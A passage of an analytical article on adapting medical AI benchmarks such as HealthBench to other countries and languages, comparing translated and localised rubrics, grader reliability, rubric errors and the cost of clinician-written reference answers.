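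These figures suggest that a model can do most of the drafting, but they don't show that specialists add only 4.4%. A specialist who sees a finished draft may accept wording they would not have chosen themselves. The remaining errors were also hard to spot. In five criteria, a Japanese term hid a foreign assumption. For example, the draft named a Japanese institution that doesn't offer the service in question. In another case, from a conversation originally in Italian, replacing only the name of a cough syrup would have made the criterion penalise a true statement about the Japanese product's ingredients.

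The paper also concludes that specialists are needed to change weights, split criteria and delete duplicates. That goes beyond the evidence. The researchers had told GPT-5.5 not to change points or to add, delete, merge or split criteria, so their experiment can't show whether it would have made such changes well.

### Did the physicians and the grader agree?

In the third stage, the two reviewers agreed on 75.6% of 911 judgments about whether an answer met a criterion, with a kappa of 0.51. The model grader, Qwen3.8-27B, agreed with the settled verdicts with a kappa of 0.70.

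The grader was probably about as reliable as one doctor. The two kappas don't show that it was better, because the first compares one doctor with another, while the second compares the grader with verdicts that doctors had already discussed and settled. On an F1 measure like the one OpenAI used for HealthBench, the grader scored 0.851 against the settled verdicts, and the two sets of individual doctors' verdicts scored 0.858 and 0.898. The doctors had an advantage, since the settled verdicts came partly from their own votes.

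### One answer, two scores

In one consultation, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, the user had acute chest pain. Claude Opus 5.5 told the user in Japanese to call 119 for an ambulance, not to drive, and to use the #7119 advice line. This is good advice in Japan, but the answer scored only 0.51 under the translated rubric. One criterion, worth 9 points, required Brazil's emergency numbers, and another penalised answers that didn't mention taking aspirin. The same answer scored 0.84 under the localised rubric, although only 4 of the 25 verdicts changed.

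The team collected three answers to this question from each of 18 models. None of the 54 answers met the emergency-number criterion in the translated version, but 48 met it in the localised one. The other six told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department but didn't give the number.

To find out how often this happens, the researchers took the 44 consultations whose conversations were identical in both versions and graded the same answers under both rubrics. A model grader can give different verdicts when it grades the same thing twice, so they first checked the criteria that had not changed and found that 7.3% of verdicts flipped. On criteria with modified wording, 17.7% flipped, so roughly ten percentage points came from the modifications. The rate was 25.5% for criteria adapted specifically to Japan.

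Many of the translated rubric's mistakes were false penalties. On criteria adapted to Japan, answers triggered penalties 7.1 percentage points less often after localisation. This evidence is limited because physicians graded answers only against the localised criteria, so nobody checked how reliable the grader was on the translated wording that the team later changed.

### Why the ranking hardly moved

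Despite the flipped verdicts, the two versions ranked the 18 models in nearly the same order. The researchers measured this with Kendall's tau. Eighteen models make 153 possible pairs. The two versions put 139 pairs in the same order and 14 in the opposite order, so

tau = (139 − 14) ÷ 153 ≈ 0.817

A tau of 1 would mean identical rankings.

A ranking can stay the same if a faulty criterion lowers every model's score by the same amount. In a made-up example, 10 of a test's 40 points are for giving the right emergency number. Three chatbots all give the correct Japanese number, but the translated criterion accepts only the Brazilian one, so each chatbot loses 10 points and their order doesn't change.

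| Chatbot | Points on the other criteria (out of 30) | Translated score | Localised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 24 | 24 ÷ 40 = 60% | 34 ÷ 40 = 85% |
| B | 18 | 18 ÷ 40 = 45% | 28 ÷ 40 = 70% |
| C | 12 | 12 ÷ 40 = 30% | 22 ÷ 40 = 55% |

The chatbots rank in the same order in both columns, so tau is 1, but every translated score is 25 points too low. A hospital that required at least 70% would reject all three chatbots under the translated test and accept A and B under the localised one.

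Errors in opposite directions also cancel out. An answer may miss points it deserves on one criterion and escape a penalty it deserves on another. On the 44 identical conversations, localisation raised the average score by only 0.018, which could be due to chance, even though more than one in six verdicts on the modified criteria flipped.

### Faults in the original criteria

The Japanese physicians also found mistakes unrelated to Japan. In a case about postpartum depression, an answer that suggested skipping or splitting a dose of sertraline could lose 10 points under one criterion and gain 7 under another. The researchers think the contradiction arose when OpenAI combined several physicians' lists. The Japanese physicians changed the +7 to −10.

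Some criteria had the wrong sign. In a case about a patient with severe chest pain, an answer lost 8 points for telling the user to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions and stay on the line. Another criterion gave 10 points for "incorrectly" stating that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, although the statement is true. One criterion stopped mid-sentence, reading only "Uses heavily technical terms like."

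Other criteria counted the same thing twice. In a case about leg cramps, an answer gained 9 points if it told the user to see a doctor if the cramps persisted, and lost 9 if it didn't. An answer that left out the advice therefore scored 18 points lower than one that gave it.

Reviewers flagged 67 criteria in the third stage. About a third of the problems came from the original HealthBench, about 18 from the model's localised drafts and about five from translation. The original faults caught at this stage affected only about 2% of the criteria, but many of these criteria carried 7 to 10 points, so each could noticeably change its consultation's score. The 79 consultations were not a random sample, so the share of faulty criteria in HealthBench as a whole could be higher or lower.

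Such faults may be hard to catch because physicians set HealthBench's weights by hand, without explaining them or formally linking them to the strength of the evidence, a practice *GAPS* (2025) criticises. A reviewer who finds weights of +7 and −10 for the same advice can't look up which physician had the better source. *GAPS* presents a rival method, which generates rubrics automatically from guidelines, but the contradictory criteria support its criticism.

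A machine translation copies all these faults, so some of the difference between the translated and localised scores comes from repairs that would improve the English test too. The researchers had two models sort the changes. Both models classified 335 criteria as changed to suit Japan and 58 as changed for general reasons, such as correcting an error. Their classifications differed for another 148.

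### What clinicians' corrections change

*HealMed* corrected translations without adapting them to each country. Over two years, 23 physicians and other medical experts worked on 1,000 English examples and their translations into eight other languages. The examples include multiple-choice questions, open questions, and pairs of statements where a model must say whether one follows from the other. One expert who knew both languages rated and corrected each machine translation. A second expert then rated it independently and checked the corrections.

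On average, the experts rated the machine translations above 4.7 out of 5 for each of accuracy, fluency and completeness, and they changed only 4.8% of the words. To see whether the changes mattered, the researchers tested 14 models on both versions of the multiple-choice and paired-statement questions. The effects were largest in the three languages with the least text online.

| Language | Words that experts changed | Average change in a model's score, up or down | Average accuracy compared with English |
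|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 9.1% | 4.9 points | 5.9 points lower |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 3.8 points | 15.4 points lower |
| Zulu | 1.1% | 5.8 points | 28.9 points lower |

Oddly, the scores moved most in Zulu, where the experts changed almost nothing. A single wrong word can ruin a medical question, but chance probably explains part of the result. Each model answered each question once, and most models ran at a setting that lets their answers vary. Most of the question sets had only 75 questions, so getting four more right or wrong would move a score by about five points. The changes were also averaged by size, ignoring direction, so random rises and falls do not cancel out. The figures therefore probably overstate the effect of the corrections.

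Even at face value, correcting the translation moved scores by only 5.8 points, so poor translation can't explain most of the 28.9-point gap in Zulu. The gap also depended on the model. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B both answered about 65% of questions correctly overall, but Qwen's accuracy was 26.8 points lower in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, while Gemma's was only 9.7 points lower. Three models built for medicine had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points, so medical training did not make up for a lack of training in the language.

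Corrections lowered the scores on the open questions in 18 of 24 combinations of language and question set. The average change was small, between 0.06 and 0.12 on a five-point scale. The researchers suspect that the model grader, GPT-5.5, favours the more literal wording of machine translation.

That grader's reliability varied by language. Its scores were within one point of the experts' for 96% of Thai answers, 89% of Chinese answers and 64% of Japanese answers. Experts didn't check its scores in Swahili or Zulu, where the models did worst.

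Corrections can also reflect local habits. Thai clinicians told the researchers that many technical terms have no authoritative Thai equivalent, so they keep the English ones. A reviewer who changes a Thai term back to English may make the text more natural for Thai doctors without fixing an error.

The experts were checking whether each translation matched its English source, so they had no reason to change the answer key. The exam questions came from countries including Spain, the United States and China. A German version of a Spanish exam question therefore still has the answer Spanish examiners expected.

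### Starting from local documents

Brazilian researchers avoided this problem by writing new questions for their test, HealthBench-BR, which is not a version of HealthBench despite its name. Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare*, collected 178 official clinical guidelines from Brazil's health ministry, which managers of the public health system must follow. GPT-5.2 wrote five pairs of statements from each guideline. One statement in each pair is faithful to the guideline, and the other changes a detail such as a dose or how often to monitor a patient. A model has to say whether each of the 1,780 statements is true or false.

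Guessing would score 50%. On the half of the guidelines that the team set aside for testing, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 78.5%. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, scored 59.4% on its own and 90.0% when the researchers gave it relevant passages from the guidelines.

HealthBench-BR suits Brazil better than a translation could, but its true-or-false statements can't show what a chatbot leaves out. The team doesn't mention having clinicians check the statements. That would be worthwhile because a statement that departs from the guideline isn't always bad medicine. For example, a slightly different monitoring interval may be safe.

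A test in local languages can also lack local medical content. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of 28,800 items in 15 languages, including Hausa, Nepali and Somali. GPT-4o generated the questions, mostly from MedlinePlus, a US National Library of Medicine website with professional translations. Two experienced health professionals and 22 native speakers then checked samples. The wording should be good, but the information comes from American pages, so a question in Somali would have the same answer whether the patient lived in Somalia or the United States.

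### When a faithful translation is the right choice

For some purposes, the text should not change to suit the reader's country. In *Multilingual Artificial Datasets for AI-Driven Cardiology*, Pratesi, Farre-Maduell and colleagues (2026) asked heart specialists in seven European countries to write reports in their own languages about invented patients. This produced 699 reports in Czech, Dutch, English, Italian, Romanian, Spanish and Swedish.

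Professional medical translators then translated 94 of the reports into the other six languages, which made 658 documents in all. A second translator checked each translation. The translators listed unclear abbreviations and phrases, which clinicians explained in a final review. For some pairs, such as Romanian to Czech, the team couldn't find qualified translators and translated through English instead. The team used a language model to translate the remaining 605 reports and released them separately, so users know which translations people have checked.

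If a Swedish discharge letter mentions a Swedish clinic, the Spanish version should mention it too, because the letter records what happened to the patient. Testers could use a collection of letters translated this way to see whether a model understands the same letter equally well in seven languages. But without reference answers to patients' questions, the collection can't show whether a chatbot's advice suits Spain.

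### Is translation enough for ranking models?

Machine translation was enough to separate strong models from weak ones in Japanese. The translated and localised versions agreed on the top two models and the bottom three, and the tau between them was high, at 0.817. This partly supports the view that all this work is unnecessary for someone who only wants to know which model is best.

The translated version was less reliable for choosing between models with similar scores. On that version, GPT-6.1-Sol scored 0.497, behind Weblab-MedLLM, a model with extra training on Japanese medical texts, at 0.517. On the localised version, GPT-6.1-Sol led by 0.574 to 0.510. A Japanese hospital choosing between the two would have picked a different model depending on which version it used.

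Some of the other changes in rank mean little. Qwen3-32B dropped from ninth to 14th, but its score fell by only 0.008. The models from ninth to 15th place in the localised version were within 0.03 of each other, so a different set of questions could easily have reordered them.

Translation also distorted the score gaps between models. Localisation raised the scores of the five commercial models by an average of 0.066 and those of the other 13 by 0.013, probably because the commercial models gave more advice suited to Japan, which the translated criteria did not credit. These gaps matter to developers deciding whether a change to a model is worthwhile. For example, Qwen3-Swallow is a version of Qwen3 with extra training on Japanese text. The basic 8-billion-parameter Swallow model beat the original by 0.048 on the translated test and by 0.108 on the localised one, so the translated test understated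 the benefit by more than half.

Rankings would become less stable if models differed more in how well they adapt to the user's country. If chatbot B in the made-up example above gave users in Japan the Brazilian emergency number, its score on the translated test would rise from 45% to 70%, and it would overtake chatbot A because of a dangerous mistake. Developers also increasingly train models with rubrics, and a model trained on the translated chest-pain criterion would get points for making that mistake.

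A team that can afford only translation could remove the criteria that mention local drugs, services or guidelines and rank the models on the rest. A clinician would still have to find those criteria, and the ranking would not measure how well each model handles advice that differs between countries.

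## What does it cost to build the data in several languages?

Clinicians' time is by far the largest cost. For the Japanese version of HealthBench, *JHealthBench-L* reports physicians' fees of about 860,000 yen for 80 cases, or nearly 11,000 yen a case. The team had planned an hour of physicians' time per case, with 30 minutes for the specialist who revised the draft and 15 for each of two reviewers. If the plan held, the physicians' hourly rate was the same as the fee per case. The commercial AI services that answered the questions and graded the answers cost $60.

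Those fees covered one language and one country, and OpenAI's physicians had already written the questions and criteria, so a team that starts from scratch in several languages has more to pay for.

| Item | What the money buys |
|---|---|
| Writing | A clinician's time to research and write each answer or rubric |
| Translation | A version in each language, from software or a professional translator |
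| Review | Two clinicians who check each version independently |
| Adjudication | Another clinician's time when the reviewers disagree |
| Recruitment | Finding clinicians who know the language and the medicine, and checking their qualifications |
| Licences | Permission to copy guideline text |
| Updates | More writing, translation and review when guidance changes |

Recruitment can take weeks. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, describes a four-week search on the freelance website Upwork. The researchers received 117 proposals, gave 19 candidates a sample task, interviewed seven and hired five. Bologna and colleagues also hired through Upwork, and warn that a freelancer's credentials could be outdated, exaggerated or false. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), researchers recruited 27 British and American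 doctors online and checked every licence number against the official register by hand. Requiring fluency in two languages would leave even fewer candidates.

Translation costs depend on how many languages the original texts are written in. For their heart reports, Pratesi and colleagues had to translate from each of seven languages into the other six, which makes 42 directions, with at least two professional translators for each. If the doctors had written everything in one language, the team would have needed only six directions.

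### Reported pay and hours

Researchers have paid clinicians very different rates. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), researchers testing triage advice hired physicians through a company that supplies expert raters. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), four nurses and a doctor wrote replies to patients' messages. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) had 20 clinicians write rubrics for an AI tool's notes on medical appointments. In *BanTMedQA*, Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026) hired ten general practitioners in Bangladesh to answer health questions people had posted on Facebook in Bangla, English or a mix of the two.

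| Source | Work | Time per item | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sense and Sensitivity* | Judging triage advice | Not comparable | $200 in the US, $125 elsewhere |
| Shah and colleagues | Writing a rubric | 17.7 minutes | $100 |
| *JHealthBench-L* | Adapting and reviewing a case | 60 minutes (planned) | About 10,750 yen |
| *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* | Writing a reply to a patient | 6 minutes (estimated) | $50 |
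| *Decide less, communicate more* | Checking a medical claim | About 20 minutes | $22 to $35 |
| Bologna and colleagues | Rating a chatbot's answer | 4 minutes, or 8 sentence by sentence | $25 |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Writing a short answer | 2 to 3 minutes | 400 to 600 taka |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Rating an answer | 1 minute | About 300 taka |

Shah and colleagues calculated that each rubric took 17.7 minutes and cost $29.50, based on 919 hours of work and about 3,100 accepted rubrics. But the final test used only 1,646 of them, so each rubric used took about 33 minutes and cost $56.

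Ahmed and colleagues compared their rates with Bangladesh's official pay scale for 2026, which will give a newly recruited government doctor about 60,000 taka a month, or 346 taka an hour, once it is fully in force. The 2,000 answers and two ratings of each cost about 60,000 taka in total, the same as one month of that doctor's pay. The cost was low partly because the answers averaged only 32 words and the team left out questions that needed a specialist. Discarding the 196 answers that at least one rater rejected also saved the cost of adjudication.

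Other reports are harder to use for estimating cost. *LLMEval-Med* (2025) describes its clinicians' pay only as "appropriate compensation". For *ProMedical* (2026), ten licensed physicians received $4 per item, but that can't be converted to an hourly rate without knowing how long each item took. *Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months, but their hours can't be worked out from that.

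A large share of a clinician panel may do work other than writing. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lists 14 clinicians from seven Chinese hospitals. Seven wrote criteria, three checked the evidence behind them, two settled disputes and two advised on the design.

### A formula for clinicians' time

A team can estimate the time for writing and reviewing as

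minutes = sN(w + Lrv) + (1 − s)NC(w + rv)

| Symbol | Meaning | Assumed value |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of questions | 500 |
| s | Share of questions that are universal | 0.6 |
| L | Number of languages | 5 |
| C | Number of countries | 8 |
| r | Reviewers for each version | 2 |
| w | Minutes to write one answer | 30 |
| v | Minutes for one reviewer to check one version | 10 |

The part before the plus sign covers universal questions, such as how sertraline works. A clinician writes each answer once, and the reviewers check it in every language. The part after it covers country-dependent questions, such as what to try first for mild depression. A clinician writes a separate answer to these for each country, and the reviewers check it in that country's main language.

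The values are assumptions. Thirty minutes of writing matches the Japanese plan and is close to the 33 minutes per rubric that Shah and colleagues used. Ten minutes of review is between the four to eight minutes in the ratings by Bologna and colleagues and the 15 in the Japanese plan. The 60% share of universal questions is a guess.

With these values, the 300 universal questions take 300 × (30 + 5 × 2 × 10) = 39,000 minutes. The 200 country-dependent questions take 200 × 8 × (30 + 2 × 10) = 80,000 minutes. The total is 119,000 minutes, or about 1,980 hours. The country-dependent questions make up 40% of the test and take about two thirds of the time.

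The work would cost about $248,000 at $125 an hour, the rate for non-US physicians in *Sense and Sensitivity*. It would cost $397,000 at $200 an hour and $50,000 at the $25 an hour that Bologna and colleagues paid.

The formula leaves out several costs. If reviewers disagreed about 10% of the 3,100 versions and an adjudicator spent ten minutes on each disputed one, that would add about 52 hours. Software can translate the universal answers for almost nothing. If professionals translated 300 answers of 150 words each into four more languages, the 180,000 words would cost $27,000 at an assumed $0.15 a word. The formula also omits recruitment, licences and updates.

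### What drives the total

This table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Hours | Cost at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 1,983 | $248,000 |
| 80% of questions are universal | 1,533 | $192,000 |
| 40% of questions are universal | 2,433 | $304,000 |
| 4 countries | 1,317 | $165,000 |
| 16 countries | 3,317 | $415,000 |
| Reviewers check every country's answers in all five languages | 4,117 | $515,000 |
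| Writing takes 2.5 minutes and review takes 1, as in Bangladesh | 183 | $23,000 |

A universal question takes 130 minutes however many countries the test covers. A country-dependent question takes 50 minutes per country, or 400 minutes for eight. Adding a ninth country would take 167 more hours, and adding a sixth language would take 100 more.

The share of universal questions could easily be lower than 60%, since Gemini marked 61% of HealthBench's rubrics as unusable in Japan or needing changes. But a rubric may need only a few criteria changed, so a team that sorted individual criteria would have to write less new material than the 40% row implies.

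The row with five languages per country matters to migrants. The original values cover medical advice for Germany in German but not in Turkish. Covering every combination of country and language would double the cost, so a team would probably choose the largest language communities in each country.

The time per answer affects the cost most. A 32-word answer that a doctor writes in two or three minutes may be enough for a question about a rash, but it could hardly cover first treatments, withdrawal symptoms, past mania and local services for someone with mild depression.

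### Licences and updates

Copyright generally protects a guideline's wording but not the medical facts in it. A clinician can usually read a guideline, write a criterion in their own words and cite the recommendation without paying. A team needs permission to publish long passages, and may need it to feed whole guidelines to a model. NICE lets people reuse much of its text free in the United Kingdom but usually charges for use abroad. WHO's standard licence allows only non-commercial reuse, so a company might have to negotiate permission. To reuse text from a subscription reference work such as BMJ Best Practice, a team needs an agreement with the publisher.

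The Japanese cost record lists no licence costs. HealthBench's licence let the team adapt and republish it for free. GPT-5.5 wrote drafts for the physicians to review, citing government agencies, medical societies and the leaflets in medicine packages.

Updating the answers costs less each year than writing them did, but the work is ongoing. *JHealthBench-L* mentions Japan's 2025 hypertension guideline and its 2026 rules on catch-up HPV vaccination as examples of content that will become outdated. If 15% of the 1,600 country-specific answers in the example needed rewriting each year, and each took as long as a new one, updates would take 240 × 50 = 12,000 minutes, or 200 hours, and cost $25,000 a year. After five years the team would have spent half as much on updates as on the original answers.

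### Ways to spend less

Models can draft rubrics for clinicians to verify. Shah and colleagues put the cost of a model-written rubric at about $0.02. In their later experiments, rankings of notes based on model and clinician rubrics agreed about as well (tau of 0.42 to 0.46) as rankings based on two clinicians' rubrics (0.38 to 0.43). Neither level of agreement is high, but the notes scored about 95% on average by then, so small differences could reorder them. The rubrics also measured whether a note recorded an appointment faithfully, which is easier to judge than whether medical advice is sound.

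If drafts cut writing time from 30 minutes to 10, the total in the example would fall only from 1,983 hours to 1,350, because the reviews would take just as long. Nobody timed the Japanese specialists with and without drafts, so this saving is uncertain.

The main risk is anchoring, in which a clinician accepts a draft because it is already on the screen. Anchoring may partly explain why the Japanese specialists rewrote only 4.4% of criteria from scratch. Drafts with substantive changes were typically 15% longer than the plain translations, because the model tended to add conditions. A clinician who approves each addition could end up with a rubric that no sensible answer satisfies. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), clinicians approved or rejected a model's edits one by one on a before-and-after screen. This is quick but draws attention to what the model changed and away from what it missed.

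A team can test for anchoring by having clinicians write a random tenth of the answers without seeing a draft, then comparing these with the answers written from drafts. In the example, that would take 95 hours (190 answers at 30 minutes each).

Clinicians can divide the work so that each checks only a sample. In the German test in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, nine physicians each judged 1,000 of the 3,800 items. All nine judged the same 200, which showed how far they agreed, and two judged each of the others. A tenth physician stepped in only when there was no majority. The nine produced 9,000 sets of ratings, compared with 34,200 if each had judged everything. Bologna and colleagues found that rating three sentences of an answer gave much the same result as rating six.

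Checking a sample shows roughly how common errors are, but it doesn't fix the errors in the unchecked versions. Suppose clinicians check 150 of the 3,100 versions in the example and find six serious mistakes. They can correct those six, but about 4% of the rest are probably wrong too. Because the sample is small, the true number of serious mistakes could be between about 60 and 260.

Random samples also contain few of the dangerous answers that clinicians most need to see. For the mental health audit, the researchers chose 375 exchanges spread across all ten levels of a model judge's safety score, so the doctors saw many replies that the judge had rated harmful. Having doctors score a sample can also reveal bias in the judge. In the Bangladeshi test, the model judge gave GPT-5-Mini's answers to standard Bangla questions 80%, while doctors gave them 58%.

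**Countries share the universal questions.** If each of the eight countries built its own 500 answers, the work would take 3,333 hours in total. Sharing the answers to universal questions would save 1,350 of those hours, or 40%, but a mistake in a shared answer would appear in all five languages. A question may also look universal when it isn't, as with advice about fish in pregnancy. One clinician in each country could confirm the sorting by spending two minutes on each question. This would take 133 hours in total, about a tenth of the time saved, and would help avoid errors in every country at once.

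**Guideline changes trigger reviews.** *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, from a Chinese team, linked every criterion that makes a medical claim to at least one source. When a NICE recommendation changes, such links could identify the answers that cite it. Without them, a clinician would have to reread all 1,600 country-specific answers each year, which would take 267 hours, not counting revisions.

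This method works only if someone watches the right documents. A Swiss answer about online therapy could become outdated because insurance rules changed, even if the depression guideline stayed the same. A guideline that nobody updates would never trigger a review. Colombia's dates from 2013, and its recommendation of amitriptyline would stay in the answer key until the health ministry changed it. Each answer therefore also needs an expiry date.

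### Languages with few specialists

A project with enough money may still struggle to find the right clinicians. *HealMed* reports that experts checked the model grader in only three languages because doctors' heavy workloads made them hard to recruit. Medical translators can also be scarce, as Pratesi and colleagues found with Romanian and Czech.

Finding enough clinicians is a particular problem in psychiatry. Nine American psychiatric clinicians designed and annotated all 203 questions in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* for use in the United States. Doing the same in eight countries would take 72 such clinicians. The budget above gives each country 200 questions of its own, which would take a writer 100 hours and each of two reviewers 33 hours. A large country could easily spare those hours, but in a country with a few dozen psychiatrists, they would reduce the time available for patients.

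Ahmed and colleagues relied on general practitioners, which suited most of the questions people had posted. Only 18 of the 1,804 questions they kept were about psychiatry, so the test is weak evidence of how well chatbots answer Bangla speakers with depression. The doctors wrote every reference answer in English, and the researchers told the models to reply in English too. This avoided the cost of reviewing answers in Bangla, but the test can't show whether a chatbot that understands a question would explain the treatment well in Bangla.

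A reasonable compromise is for general practitioners to write the answers and the few specialists to check only those where a mistake could do serious harm, such as answers about mania or suicide. Clinicians who have emigrated could check the language, but somebody practising in the country has to confirm that the advice is still current there.

### Who might pay?

Developers have the most obvious reason to pay, because they sell the chatbots and can use the results to improve them. OpenAI built HealthBench and released it for free, so the Japanese team could build on it. But a developer that pays for a test can influence which countries and questions it covers. Clinicians can have conflicts of interest too. In the Chinese project, physicians declared any that involved the models, related products or guideline-writing organisations, and those with a direct conflict did not take part in the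 final decision on the affected criteria.

Health ministries know the local guidelines and services, and already employ many of the clinicians. A Japanese government research programme supported *JHealthBench-L*. But ministries may be reluctant to pay for answers that expose weaknesses in their own guidance, and a ministry in a poor country may need its doctors for more urgent work.

Research funders have paid for international work. The European Union's Horizon Europe programme, for example, supported the seven-language heart reports. But grants usually end after a few years, while guidelines keep changing. The $25,000 a year for updates in the example is less than one researcher's salary in many countries, but somebody has to commit to paying it indefinitely.

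Research funders could pay for the universal questions, ministries could supply clinicians for the local ones, and developers could pay an annual fee to an independent body that maintains the whole set. The fees would cover updates, but developers would not choose the answers.

### Would the money be better spent on patients?

The best argument against spending $248,000 on reference answers is that nobody knows whether a higher score makes people healthier. *JHealthBench-L* warns that its scores don't guarantee clinical safety. A chatbot that answers the test questions correctly could still fail in practice, because people leave out important symptoms or misunderstand the advice. A study that follows patients can detect these failures, which an answer key would miss.

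The depression trial outlined earlier, which compares three kinds of advice for Turkish speakers in Germany, would need about 1,155 people. The same $248,000 would provide $215 for each of them, which might cover recruitment, online questionnaires and a small payment, but probably not clinical interviews. The trial would let researchers answer a question that they can't answer with an answer key, but only for one condition, one group of patients and the version of the chatbot they tested.

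A set of reference answers is much cheaper to reuse. At the prices in the Japanese cost record, using Gemini 3.8 Flash to grade three answers from a new model to each of the 79 consultations would cost about $2.60. A developer could repeat that test after every update but couldn't run a trial each time. Researchers also need some clinician-checked answers before a trial begins, because it would be wrong to give people with depression a chatbot that nobody had tested for dangerous advice.

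A funder could split the money between a smaller set of questions and the trial. A set of 150 questions in the same proportions would cost about $74,000, leaving $174,000, or $150 per person, for the trial. If a chatbot got 80% of the answers right, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points with 150 questions, compared with 3.5 with 500. The smaller set could therefore identify a bad chatbot but not rank the leading ones. Researchers could also test the chatbots in the trial on the same questions and see whether the ones with higher scores helped patients more. With only three chatbots the comparison would be weak, but funders could repeat it across trials before paying for answers in more languages.
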